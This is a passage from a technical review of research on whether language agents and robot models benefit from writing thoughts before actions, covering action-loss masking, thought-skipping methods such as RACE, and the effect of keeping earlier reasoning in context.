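They first measured how often the agent's action matched the teacher's on held-out steps from GPT-5.4's trajectories. During training, accuracy rose in parallel for direct actions and for actions taken after a thought. Much of the improvement was therefore present before the agent wrote anything.

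The two kinds of action also agreed with each other more often at later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This is limited additional evidence, because the minimum possible agreement rises as both kinds match the teacher more often. They must agree at 20% of steps or more if each matches the teacher at 60%, and at 80% or more if each matches at 90%.

Liu and colleagues also ran the agents through whole tasks, because matching the teacher's next step doesn't guarantee finishing a task. They used types of task that they had left out of training. In ALFWorld, these were cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and finding and placing two objects. The agents did better when they wrote thoughts, but the advantage stayed about the same from checkpoint to checkpoint.

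A success rate over whole tasks is a noisy measure, since an agent can recover from a bad action or waste a good one. So they also asked GPT-5.4 which of the two actions was better at individual steps. It preferred the action chosen after a thought at a steady rate across checkpoints, and its verdicts agreed with human judgement in 93% of 100 cases that they checked. (The judging prompt that they print lists the action chosen after a thought first. If they never swapped the order, a judge with a bias towards the first option would distort the level of this preference, though probably not its trend.)

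Liu and colleagues conclude that training makes the correct action more predictable from the prompt but doesn't increase the advantage of reasoning first. This seems right as a description of their curves, but there are three reasons to be careful about what it implies.

Reasoning can improve during training even if the gap in success rate between acting with and without thoughts stays the same. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks when it acts directly and 50% when it writes thoughts, and later in training on 70% and 80%. It does better with thoughts by 10 points both times, but thoughts reduce its failures by a sixth at first (from 60% to 50% of tasks) and by a third later (from 30% to 20%). It's not obvious that the gap in points is the better measure of how useful the thoughts are.

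Forcing a direct action also gives the model an unusual input. The action tag always followed a passage of reasoning in training, but in the test it comes right after the prompt. This could make D too low, which would exaggerate the benefit of writing thoughts. It could also affect the trend. An untrained model may not write a valid command after the tag, so some of the early rise in direct accuracy may come from learning to do so.

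I think the most important limitation is the lack of an action-only agent (A). Direct actions improved during training on thoughts and actions together, but without A we can't tell whether the thoughts improved them. The student was copying GPT-5.4's actions the whole time, and this alone might have produced the same rise in D.

### Conflicting thoughts

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the thought and the prompt point to different actions. They replaced the agent's thought with a randomly chosen one that had led to a different action, cut it off at various points, added the action tag and recorded the agent's action. Later checkpoints more often took the action they would have taken without any thought. The trend was clearest when little of the inserted thought remained. It appeared in all three environments, in a Llama model and during reinforcement learning.

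This is evidence that the thought loses influence as training goes on, but the agent may also be getting better at ignoring thoughts that don't fit its situation. If it is standing in a kitchen and the inserted thought comes from a game about fetching a pillow from a sofa, it is right to ignore the thought. A thought that breaks off early may not recommend any action at all. The test would be more convincing if the inserted thought fitted the current situation and argued for a different action that was available there.

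Agents also stuck to the direct action more often on unfamiliar kinds of task than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents reason worse about unfamiliar tasks, so their reasoning is less likely to change the action. Greater confidence in the direct action does not seem to explain the difference, because agents gave the same direct action about as consistently on both kinds of task.

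The overall trend runs against an earlier finding about question answering. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) measured what they call the indirect effect of reasoning. They take a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a version of it with one detail changed, here Neptune for Vulcan. They then ask the original question with the reasoning that belongs to the changed one. If Y₀₀ is 1 when the model answers correctly with the original reasoning and 0 otherwise, and Y₀₁ is the same for the swapped reasoning, the indirect effect is

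$$IE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}].$$

A large value means the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. Paul and colleagues found larger values in models whose training included instructions or chains of thought, and they suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning can make a model depend on it more. However, they compared different models, which differ in many other ways, while Liu and colleagues followed the same model through training. Differences between the tasks might also explain the disagreement. An agent's prompt often narrows the next action down to a few candidates, whereas a question may give few clues to its answer.

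### The argument from attention

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation of why agents would drift towards the prompt. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. When the model writes token t, each earlier token i contributes a value vector v_i, and the model adds these up with weights α_{t,i} that sum to 1:

$$o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i.$$

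Now let t be a token of the action and L_t the loss on it, and write δ_t for the gradient of that loss with respect to the sum o_t. The gradient that reaches the value vector of token i is then

$$\nabla_{v_i} L_t = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t.$$

The factor δ_t is the same for every earlier token, so along this path a token receives training signal in proportion to the attention it gets. The model computes each value vector as v_i = W z_i, where z_i is its internal representation of the token and W is a matrix of weights. The gradient for W therefore splits into a part from the history h and a part from the thought r:

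$$\nabla_{W} L_t = \sum_{i \in h} \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t z_i^\top + \sum_{i \in r} \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t z_i^\top.$$

Liu and colleagues found that when their agents wrote actions, nearly 80% of the attention fell on the prompt. They also measured gradients, adding up the gradient's size at each token's internal representation. The prompt's share of the total was about 73% in ALFWorld, 77 to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83 to 85% in BFCL. The team therefore argues that if the prompt already contains clues to the right action, the action loss will mostly strengthen the route from prompt to action, leaving the thought with small corrections.

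The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the prompt determines the action. Because prompts are long, they can receive a large share of the attention in total even when each token receives little. If a context has 900 prompt tokens and 100 thought tokens, and the prompt receives 80% of the attention, each thought token still gets more than twice as much as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues report totals because they regard the length of the prompt as part of the problem. They also report that more than half of the positions with the highest attention are in the prompt, which makes length a less complete explanation for the prompt's large share.

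The agent may also attend to the prompt just to copy an action's wording, because the ALFWorld prompt lists the available actions and the agent has to reproduce one exactly. If a thought ends with a decision to look in the fridge, the agent still has to find "go to fridge 1" in the list and copy it. It would then attend heavily to the prompt even though the thought had determined the action.

The argument also has a gap when a thought names the next action outright. The action is then easy to predict, so L_t and δ_t are both close to zero and the model learns very little from the action loss. In that case, direct actions more plausibly improve through the loss on the thought, since a model that learns to name the right action is also learning to choose it.

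The best support for the explanation comes from tasks with short prompts. Liu and colleagues trained models on MATH (competition mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and found that agreement between direct answers and answers after reasoning did not increase over training. This is what they would expect if long prompts cause the drift. But these tasks differ from ALFWorld in other ways. Many competition problems need several steps of calculation, which a model can't easily do before writing its first word, and the problems don't share a small set of recurring moves. Varying the length of the history within a single environment would test whether prompt length causes the drift.

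### Masking the action loss

If the action loss causes the shortcut, removing some of that loss should help. Liu and colleagues chose 30% of the training examples at random and removed the loss on their action tokens, but kept it on the thought and on the tag that opens the action. They trained on the other 70% as usual. The Qwen3-8B scores below are means over three runs, apparently on the unfamiliar kinds of task.

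| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Action loss masked on 10% of examples | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Masked on 30% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Masked on 50% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Masked on 70% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO, masked on 30% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

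Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Liu and colleagues used a response from a different prompt as the one to avoid.

FRODO is the method that Paul and colleagues developed to make models depend on their reasoning. One small model writes the reasoning, and they use DPO to make it prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. Another small model reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. In addition to the usual loss, this second model gets a counterfactual loss,

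$$-\log p(y_l \mid x, r_l),$$

where r_l is faulty reasoning about question x and y_l is the wrong answer it leads to. So the model learns to give different answers to the same question, depending on the reasoning. This attacks the shortcut head-on, because the question alone no longer determines the answer. A ranking loss also pushes the correct answer to score higher after correct reasoning than after faulty reasoning. On four question-answering tasks, accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher than with standard fine-tuning.

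Masking does about as well as these more elaborate methods. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scores higher than FRODO in ALFWorld (0.63 against 0.61) and lower in the other two environments. Combined with DPO, it has the best score in all three.

The benefit of masking seems real only in the aggregate, and the pattern across masking rates does not fit the proposed explanation well. Masking 10% of the examples gives three quarters of the ALFWorld gain, and masking 70% gives slightly less than that. If the action loss strengthened a shortcut each time it was applied, removing seven times as much of it should make more difference. Perhaps the agent also needs practice at acting, and losing that practice cancels out the benefit of weakening the shortcut. Or perhaps masking mainly prevents overfitting, because the agents go through the same trajectories five times and action tokens are few and repetitive.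 A control that removed the loss from a similar number of thought tokens could help distinguish these explanations.

An agent trained with an action loss on only 30% of its examples does at least as well as one trained with it on all of them. Either a few actions are enough to learn from, or the agent learns much of what it needs from the thoughts.

Liu and colleagues then applied the mask during reinforcement learning, where the agent writes its own thoughts. They used GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On unfamiliar tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 0.86 to 0.89 in ALFWorld, from 0.40 to 0.44 in ScienceWorld and from 0.63 to 0.69 in BFCL. The 4-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Across both models and all three environments, the average gain was 4.3 points on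 unfamiliar tasks and 2.2 on familiar ones, and no score fell. The individual differences are small, but their consistency makes it hard to attribute them all to chance.

Liu and colleagues also ran their earlier tests on the agents trained with masking. The gap between acting with and without thoughts was generally larger than before in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed. Later checkpoints no longer became more resistant to conflicting thoughts. Both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts, although they call the change in the gap supportive but not definitive.

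### Robots that train with thoughts and act without them

Robotics researchers have run the comparison missing from these experiments. They have a practical reason to, since generating text before every movement slows a robot down. They use vision-language-action models, which produce movement commands from a camera image and an instruction. The models' thoughts contain the current subtask, the locations of objects in the image, or the direction the arm should move.

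*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such thoughts might help. Learning to write them could give the model better internal representations of the scene. They could serve as a curriculum, in which the model learns the easy step from thought to movement before the hard one from image to movement. Or the extra tokens could give the model more computation. Chen and colleagues designed a training method to isolate each possibility, using the same robot demonstrations throughout. Other models had added the thoughts to the demonstrations afterwards, so the thoughts were both teacher-written and post-hoc.

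They tested all the methods on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They also tested the most promising ones on a real robot, with tasks based on Bridge, a larger and more varied dataset.

| Training method | Writes thoughts at test time | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | no | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Thought before every action | yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
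| Dropout: thoughts omitted from some examples | no | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training: thoughts first, actions afterwards | no | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Co-training: thoughts and actions in separate examples | no | 69.3% | |
| Scaffolding: thoughts in the text but masked from the loss | no | 70.3% | |
| Empty tokens in place of thoughts | empty tokens only | 63.4 to 63.9% | |

The dropout model is the closest match to a trained agent that skips its thoughts. Its advantage over Liu and colleagues' forced direct action is that some of its training examples had no thoughts, so it was also trained to act directly.

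On LIBERO-90, almost all of the gain remains when the model acts without thoughts. D − A accounts for 9.0 of the 9.2 points in T − A. Each score comes from 13,500 simulated attempts and has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the result is precise. It clearly favours the view that training on thoughts improves the model's direct actions.

The results are different on Bridge, where the model that writes thoughts gains 27 points over action-only training. The dropout model keeps only about 10 of those points, and the model with pre-training keeps 19. These scores are much less certain, since they appear to rest on 111 attempts per method, with standard errors between 4 and 5 points. Dropout's 10-point advantage over action-only training could be chance, but its 17-point deficit against the model that writes thoughts is less likely to be.

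Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how varied the tasks are. LIBERO-90 has so few tasks that the thoughts for each one hardly change and a model can absorb them, while Bridge has thousands. On Bridge, the robot picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it acted without thoughts. When it wrote them, it could mark where an object unseen in training was and then grasp it correctly.

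In the remaining rows, empty tokens made the model worse, so extra length or computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for this model of about a billion parameters. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in that the model gets no loss on the thoughts, and it scores 6.1 points lower. Most of the improvement in direct action therefore depends on learning to write the thoughts, which corresponds to the term −log p(r | h) in the training loss. This fits poorly with the view that the action loss produces nearly all of the gain. However, learning to write thoughts helped much less in co-training, where the thoughts and actions never appeared together.

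*Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter model. In half of the training examples the model wrote a thought and then acted, in a quarter it acted directly, and in a quarter it followed a thought supplied to it. A marker in the prompt indicated which to do. On nine simulated tasks, the model trained on this mix beat the usual action-only model at every amount of data tested, from 300 to 3,000 demonstrations. On a subset of the harder tasks, it did about as well acting directly as thinking first.

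Thoughts could still influence that model's actions. Its performance improved when Mazzaglia and colleagues replaced its own thoughts with correct ones from the program that had solved the tasks. Its own thoughts probably added nothing because they contained nothing the model didn't already take into account when it acted directly. Mazzaglia and colleagues favour the view that thoughts improve what the model learns about its environment, but they expect tasks that need memory or more complex reasoning to benefit from thoughts at test time as well.

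Results for a household robot suggest that the gain comes from both. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that turns a command such as "clean the bedroom" into a subtask such as "pick up pillow" before it moves. The complete system worked best. A version that was trained on subtasks but didn't generate them when it ran came second, ahead of a version that was not trained on them.

Thoughts can also make a capable agent worse. *Aux-Think* (2025) trains a navigation agent on reasoning but runs it without any, because mistakes in the written reasoning can compound along a route. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared driving and manipulation models that think before deciding with models that decide and then explain. The models that decided first did better than both those that thought first and those trained without thoughts. But the models that thought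 first depended heavily on their thoughts. When Lin and colleagues gave one an incorrect thought with the same camera image, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. A thought can evidently control the action without improving it. Lin and colleagues warn that the two kinds of model were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the thought.

### How far this carries over to language agents

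Experiments on question answering suggest that the effect isn't limited to robots. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned small models on explanations written by Mistral-7B, which had seen the correct answers. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone, 67.2% when the explanation came before the answer and 70.9% when it came after. A model that answers first can't use the explanation at test time, so its entire 7.8-point gain must come from training.

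What GPT-2 learned from the explanations may not be reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation, and the score was still 69.6% when the shuffled text came after the answer, but fell to 34.6% when it came before. They found that a few key words linking the question to the answer were enough for the full benefit. If agents' thoughts work the same way, some of their value in training comes from marking which parts of a long history matter.

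There are still good reasons not to assume that the robot results fully apply to language agents. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) points out that a robot has to connect thoughts in ordinary language with actions that aren't language, and argues that fine-tuning alone can't guarantee this connection. A robot that does equally well without its thoughts may never have learned to connect them to its actions. A language agent's thoughts and actions are part of the same text, which should make the thoughts easier to use.

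Language agents also face tasks in which the next action isn't visible in the current observation. On the web, a thought may be the agent's only record of a page it has left. Even when the history contains everything the agent needs, it may have to infer the right action. In a test from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the agent reads at the start of the history which of two files is locked, and later reads that this has changed. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, it tended to use the outdated information, moving the now-locked file in 17 cases and the now-unlocked file in only 4. When it reasoned first, its action followed the reasoning. On tasks like this one, I expect T − D to be large and much of it to remain after training on thoughts.

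## Does every step need a thought?

When Yao and colleagues let their ALFWorld agent decide when to write a thought, it wrote five thoughts for sixteen actions. Many later agents write a thought before every action, which makes them slow and expensive to run. In some environments, trained agents can skip more than half of these thoughts and still complete about as many tasks. There is much less evidence on whether developers could also have left the skipped thoughts out of the training data.

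Researchers have mixed formats in three ways. Some combine trajectories with different styles of reasoning in one dataset. Some train on trajectories that have thoughts at only some steps. Others have the agent write a thought at every step but vary whether earlier thoughts stay in the context.

### Mixing styles of reasoning

For *FireAct*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions in ReAct, chain-of-thought and Reflexion formats. In the chain-of-thought format, it reasoned once and answered from memory, which they recorded as a single thought followed by an answer action. The Reflexion format was like ReAct, except that GPT-4 also reflected on its progress at the sixth and tenth rounds and could change its approach. They added 187 chain-of-thought and 47 Reflexion trajectories to 500 ReAct ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each mix.

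| Training data | HotpotQA score | Average rounds per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.4% | 3.2 |
| ReAct and chain of thought | 41.0% | 2.7 |
| ReAct and Reflexion | 38.8% | 3.8 |
| All three | 40.0% | 3.0 |

With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences between scores mean very little. Adding chain of thought helped the Llama-2 models and hurt the CodeLlama models. The full mix was the worst option for the two smaller CodeLlama models and the best for the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right mix depends on the model, but chance could also produce a pattern like this.

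They also wanted to know whether the agents picked a suitable style for each question. Choosing a method at random would have scored 32.4%, and choosing the best method for each question in hindsight would have scored 52.0%. They conclude that the agents chose better than random but could improve a lot. Scoring above 32.4% doesn't show that the agents chose better than random, because the agent trained only on ReAct trajectories had no choice to make and still scored 39.4%. The 52.0% is also too high a target, since it includes questions that one of the methods got right by luck.

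Adding chain-of-thought trajectories helped most clearly when GPT-3.5 was trained on three question sets at once. Its score rose from 55.5% to 72.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, and from 43.2% to 50.4% on Bamboogle, a set of hard multi-step questions. But the addition also increased the number of training trajectories from 1,344 to 2,470, which may explain part of the gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored highest (68.6%) when it was simply prompted to answer without thoughts or searches.

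Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that knowing when to use a tool or reflect was "still far from being solved". But their experiment is little help in deciding whether a given step needs a thought, because every action in the data still had one before it. The main thing missing from the chain-of-thought trajectories was searching.

### Planning every few steps

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent writes a plan, which stays in the context and guides the agent's actions until the next plan. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and a game of their own in which the agent explores a network and sees only the part near it.

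They first prompted Llama-3.3-70B, without training it, to plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both games, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, which suggests that it kept replacing its plans before they could produce results.

Their account of when to plan compares the new plan with the one the agent already has. If c_t is the context at step t, p_{t−1} the current plan, p_t a new one and V the expected future reward, the advantage of planning is

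$$A_{plan}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right].$$

Making a new plan is worthwhile when the benefit outweighs the extra tokens and any instability from changing course. The benefit is small while the old plan still fits, and larger after something unexpected happens. So a step can depend on an earlier thought without needing a new one.

When Paglieri and colleagues prompted models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers turned to training. They had Llama-3.3-70B generate 1,024 Crafter trajectories, planning at intervals they drew at random between 2 and 12 steps for each trajectory. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the plans and actions, and another on the same actions with the plans deleted. Each copy had a prompt that matched its format.

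This is close to the clean comparison that *TimeWarp* and the older experiments lacked. The student trained with plans made significantly more progress in the game than the one trained on actions alone, and stayed closer to the original model. The plans appeared at random intervals, so the student benefited from them even though the data contained no information about when a plan was needed.

Paglieri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to teach the agent when to plan, rewarding progress in the game and penalizing the tokens in its plans. The agent that had already trained on plans stayed ahead of the one that had not. But when they skipped the fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the agent allowed to plan did worse than the one that only acted, so a model without the fine-tuning can write plans without being able to benefit from them.

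A higher penalty made the trained agent plan less without much harm to its performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agent had absorbed some of its planning into its weights. The final agent's average reward was effectively the same as its much larger teacher's (0.387 compared with 0.379), but it generated 85% fewer tokens.

The agent's timing was still far from ideal. According to a language model judge, the share of plans the agent completed rose from 16% to 20% after reinforcement learning, and the share it replaced in response to changed circumstances rose from 35% to 41%. If those categories don't overlap, about two in five of the trained agent's plans were neither completed nor replaced for a good reason.

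### Testing whether a thought can go

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method called RACE (Reasoning Adaptation through Cross-Turn Estimation) to test thoughts one at a time instead of spacing them at intervals.

One study began by measuring how long a thought remains useful. It took successful trajectories by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld and WebShop, deleted every thought after a certain step, and had the model choose each later action four more times. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others let the model recover the original actions for several more steps.

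Generating all those actions is slow, so they looked for a cheaper measure. They settled on the average log-probability of the original action's tokens. For action a_j, with M_j tokens and context h, this is

$$\ell(a_j \mid h) = \frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{m=1}^{M_j} \log p(a_{j,m} \mid h, a_{j,<m}).$$

When deleting thoughts lowered this score only slightly, the model usually recovered the original action. Larger falls went with less reliable recovery. Scoring is much faster than generating because the action's text already exists. The algorithm works as follows:

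1. Score every action in the trajectory with all of the thoughts in place.
2. Keep the first thought. From the second step onwards, delete the current step's thought, leave everything after it unchanged, and rescore the current action and all later ones.
3. If no score has fallen by more than a threshold ε, make the deletion permanent and use the new scores from then on. Otherwise, put the thought back.
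4. Move to the next step and repeat.

Consider an invented trajectory in which an agent has to put a clean knife in a drawer:

| Step | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a knife, clean it and put it in a drawer. Start with the countertop. | go to countertop 1 |
| 2 | There is a knife here, so take it. | take knife 1 |
| 3 | Clean the knife, then use drawer 2, which is closest to the sink. | clean knife 1 |
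| 4 | Now put it in the drawer. | put knife 1 in drawer 2 |

The next table gives invented scores. A score closer to zero means the action is more likely. The threshold is 0.001, the value Cheng and colleagues use. Each fall is measured from the last version the algorithm accepted.

| Version of the trajectory | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Largest fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thoughts | −0.0100 | −0.0200 | −0.0300 | | |
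| Without thought 2 | −0.0106 | −0.0203 | −0.0302 | 0.0006 | remove thought 2 |
| Without thoughts 2 and 3 | −0.0106 | −0.0209 | −0.9000 | 0.8698 | keep thought 3 |
| Without thoughts 2 and 4 | −0.0106 | −0.0203 | −0.0310 | 0.0008 | remove thought 4 |

The algorithm removes thought 2 because the plan and the sight of the knife make the next action obvious. Removing thought 3 hardly affects the cleaning action, but it leaves the agent with no particular reason to choose drawer 2. The typical probability of a token in action 4 therefore falls from about 97% to 41%. A test that considered only the current action would have removed thought 3. Because the algorithm keeps thought 3, it can also remove thought 4. The final trajectory has thoughts at steps 1 and 3.

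The threshold is very strict. If an action has six tokens and removing a thought lowers the probability of just one of them from 99% to 98%, the score falls by about 0.0017 and the thought stays. Small falls can add up over successive removals, but Cheng and colleagues allow at most 30 steps per attempt, so the total for any one action can't exceed 0.029.

A weakness of the method is that it rescores later actions but not later thoughts. Suppose thought 4 had instead been "Put it in drawer 2". Action 4 would have remained likely without thought 3, so the algorithm would have removed thought 3 and kept thought 4. A student trained on the result would learn to name drawer 2 without giving a reason. That matters little in this example, but if thought 3 had been a calculation and thought 4 had only repeated the answer, the student would learn to state answers without working them out.

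### Training agents to skip thoughts

At the fine-tuning stage, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on successful trajectories written by a teacher, the large open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3.5-9B itself scored the teacher's trajectories to decide which thoughts were unnecessary, and then trained on the versions with those thoughts removed.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the student learned from its own attempts. Cheng and colleagues ran the removal test on each successful attempt. They excluded removable thoughts from the usual objective, so that success wouldn't reinforce them, and added a loss that trained the student to end its thought immediately at those steps. Failed attempts contributed to training as usual.

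In one ScienceWorld attempt, the resulting agent still wrote a thought at the start and another after an action failed. Its task was to make violet paint, and it began with a long thought about mixing red and blue. It then tried to pick up the red paint, which failed because the paint was a liquid. In its second thought, it decided to pour the paint into a cup instead. It then poured in the blue paint, mixed the two and finished the task without writing another thought.

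The table below compares RACE with standard fine-tuning on the full trajectories followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. In AppWorld tasks, the agent operates simulated phone, email and other apps, and in DeepSearch tasks, it answers questions with a search tool. "Tokens" is the average number of reasoning tokens per attempt. AdaptThink is an earlier method by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) for teaching models when to reason. Cheng and colleagues adapted it to agents by adding a small reward for the share of steps without a thought in each successful attempt.

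| | Standard success | Standard tokens | RACE success | RACE tokens | Change in tokens | AdaptThink success | AdaptThink tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 2,073 | 73.3% | 1,403 | −32.3% | 64.5% | 1,252 |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 2,702 | 53.4% | 535 | −80.2% | 44.6% | 748 |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 3,545 | 65.1% | 1,900 | −46.4% | 68.7% | 2,381 |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 2,163 | 35.0% | 822 | −62.0% | 33.5% | 1,481 |

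RACE's success rate was slightly lower than the standard method's in three environments and slightly higher in WebShop. All four differences are smaller than one standard error, so the results are consistent with no loss. But they don't rule out a loss of a few points, especially on DeepSearch, which has only 400 test questions.

On AppWorld, AdaptThink completed 402 of the 585 tasks and RACE completed 381, although AdaptThink used more tokens. That gap is a little over one standard error. RACE's leads of about 9 points on ScienceWorld and WebShop are much harder to attribute to chance. It isn't clear whether the AdaptThink agent, like RACE, started by fine-tuning on DeepSeek's trajectories. If it didn't, part of RACE's lead may come from that fine-tuning.

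Prompting an untrained Qwen3.5-9B to skip unnecessary thoughts did little to reduce its reasoning, which fell by 4% on ScienceWorld and 11% on WebShop but rose on the other two benchmarks. DART, which also requires no training, worked better. It has the model draft several actions without reasoning first, then write a thought only if the drafts disagree. This cut reasoning tokens by 25 to 36% on every benchmark except DeepSearch, with about the same success, though that figure presumably leaves out the tokens used for the drafts. So even an untrained model faces many steps where a thought makes little difference.

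The token savings in the RACE experiment came from two sources. The agent skipped some thoughts entirely and changed the length of others.

| | Steps without a thought, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Tokens per thought, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 37.2% | 69.7% | 132 | 273 |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 55.7% | 144 | 101 |
| AppWorld | 7.7% | 52.2% | 273 | 302 |
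| DeepSearch | 1.8% | 5.8% | 259 | 117 |

In ScienceWorld, the agent ended up writing fewer but longer thoughts. On DeepSearch, it still wrote a thought at 94% of steps, so the 62% saving there came almost entirely from shorter thoughts. That saving is useful, but it isn't evidence that steps don't need thoughts. The agent may have rarely skipped a thought because each search brings back new text that it has to interpret.

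Most of the skipping in WebShop and AppWorld appeared only during reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that practice at acting directly makes the agent's direct actions more likely, so more thoughts pass the removal test and the agent learns to skip those as well. Ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the same fine-tuned agent, instead raised the average reasoning on AppWorld from 3,330 tokens to 8,574, with a 67.2% success rate.

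Skipping too many thoughts can lower an agent's success rate. When Cheng and colleagues kept the loss for ending thoughts but stopped excluding removable thoughts from the usual objective, the WebShop agent's reasoning fell to 124 tokens per attempt and its success rate fell from 53.4% to 46.0%. In ScienceWorld, the same change cut reasoning from 1,403 tokens to 609 with almost no effect on success. So RACE probably left some unnecessary thoughts in ScienceWorld, while the few it left in WebShop seem to have been useful.

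### Keeping earlier thoughts in the context

An agent can safely skip a thought when an earlier one still provides what it needs, but only if the program keeps that earlier thought in the context. Some programs delete each thought once the agent has acted, which leaves the agent able to see what it did and what happened, but not why it did it.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a family of models that the company MiniMax trained for what it calls interleaved thinking. When the model runs, each new thought can draw on all the previous ones as well as on the observations. The fine-tuning trajectories interleave thoughts, actions and observations, and MiniMax kept only those that scored well against a reward for the type of task. For search and office tasks, a rotating set of strong teacher models wrote the trajectories.

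MiniMax (2025), the model's developer, published figures for what happens when a program removes the earlier thoughts. Among the benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified tests agents on bugs in real software, Tau² on customer-service tasks, BrowseComp on facts hard to find on the web, and GAIA on questions that require tools such as web search.

| Benchmark | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts removed |
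|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |

The 2.2-point difference on SWE-Bench Verified is 11 of its 500 problems and could easily be chance. The 23-point difference on Tau² would be hard to get by chance even with only a hundred tasks. In its 2026 report, MiniMax again claims consistent gains from keeping earlier thoughts, with the largest on tasks such as search and software engineering, but gives no figures. Its earlier results fit that claim for search but not for software engineering.

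Even if the figures are accurate, they compare two ways of running one model. MiniMax trained M2 with its earlier thoughts in the context, so removing them gives it an unfamiliar input, much as forcing a direct action does. A model trained without earlier thoughts, as Liu and colleagues trained their agents in the text games, might learn to restate what it needs at each step and perform almost as well. A fair comparison would train and test a second M2 with the earlier thoughts removed. Ideally, it would also separate the benefit of writing a thought from the benefit of keeping it in the context, as the file-lock study, *Computation, Not Memory*, does.

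MiniMax itself doesn't always keep earlier thoughts. In its search tests of M2.7, a later model in the series, the program deleted all the model's replies and search results whenever the conversation filled more than 30% of the maximum context. M2.7 still scored 77.8 on BrowseComp. Because the search results were deleted too, this is closer to restarting the search than to testing the effect of removing thoughts, but it means an agent can do well on long searches without an unbroken record of its reasoning.

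Programs can also drop an agent's earlier thoughts unintentionally. MiniMax, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to pass a model's reasoning back to it, and that many applications didn't pass it back even when their interface allowed it. Losing earlier thoughts would be particularly bad for an agent trained to skip thoughts. In the invented example, the agent would have no thought at step 4 and no record of having chosen drawer 2. RACE's savings therefore depend on a program that passes the agent's earlier thoughts back to it.

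### Redundant at a step, useful in training

If removing a thought leaves the action just as likely, the scoring model didn't need the thought at that step. Another model might need it, as might the same model earlier in training. The WebShop agent skipped 7% of its thoughts after fine-tuning and 56% after reinforcement learning, although the tasks were no easier.

A model may also be able to act without a thought partly because it was trained with thoughts. In Chen, Belkhale and colleagues' LIBERO-90 experiment, robots trained with thoughts kept almost all of the resulting gain when they acted without them. Most of the thoughts would have looked redundant in a removal test, but a developer who then deleted them from the training data would probably have ended up with a worse robot.

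Cheng and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning alone, a student trained on shortened trajectories came within 1.9 points of one trained on the full trajectories in every environment. The thoughts that the test removed evidently contributed little to training. But the test probably removed few thoughts outside ScienceWorld, since the student rarely skipped thoughts in the other environments. The student later learned to skip half of its thoughts in WebShop and AppWorld, but only after training on nearly all of the teacher's thoughts.

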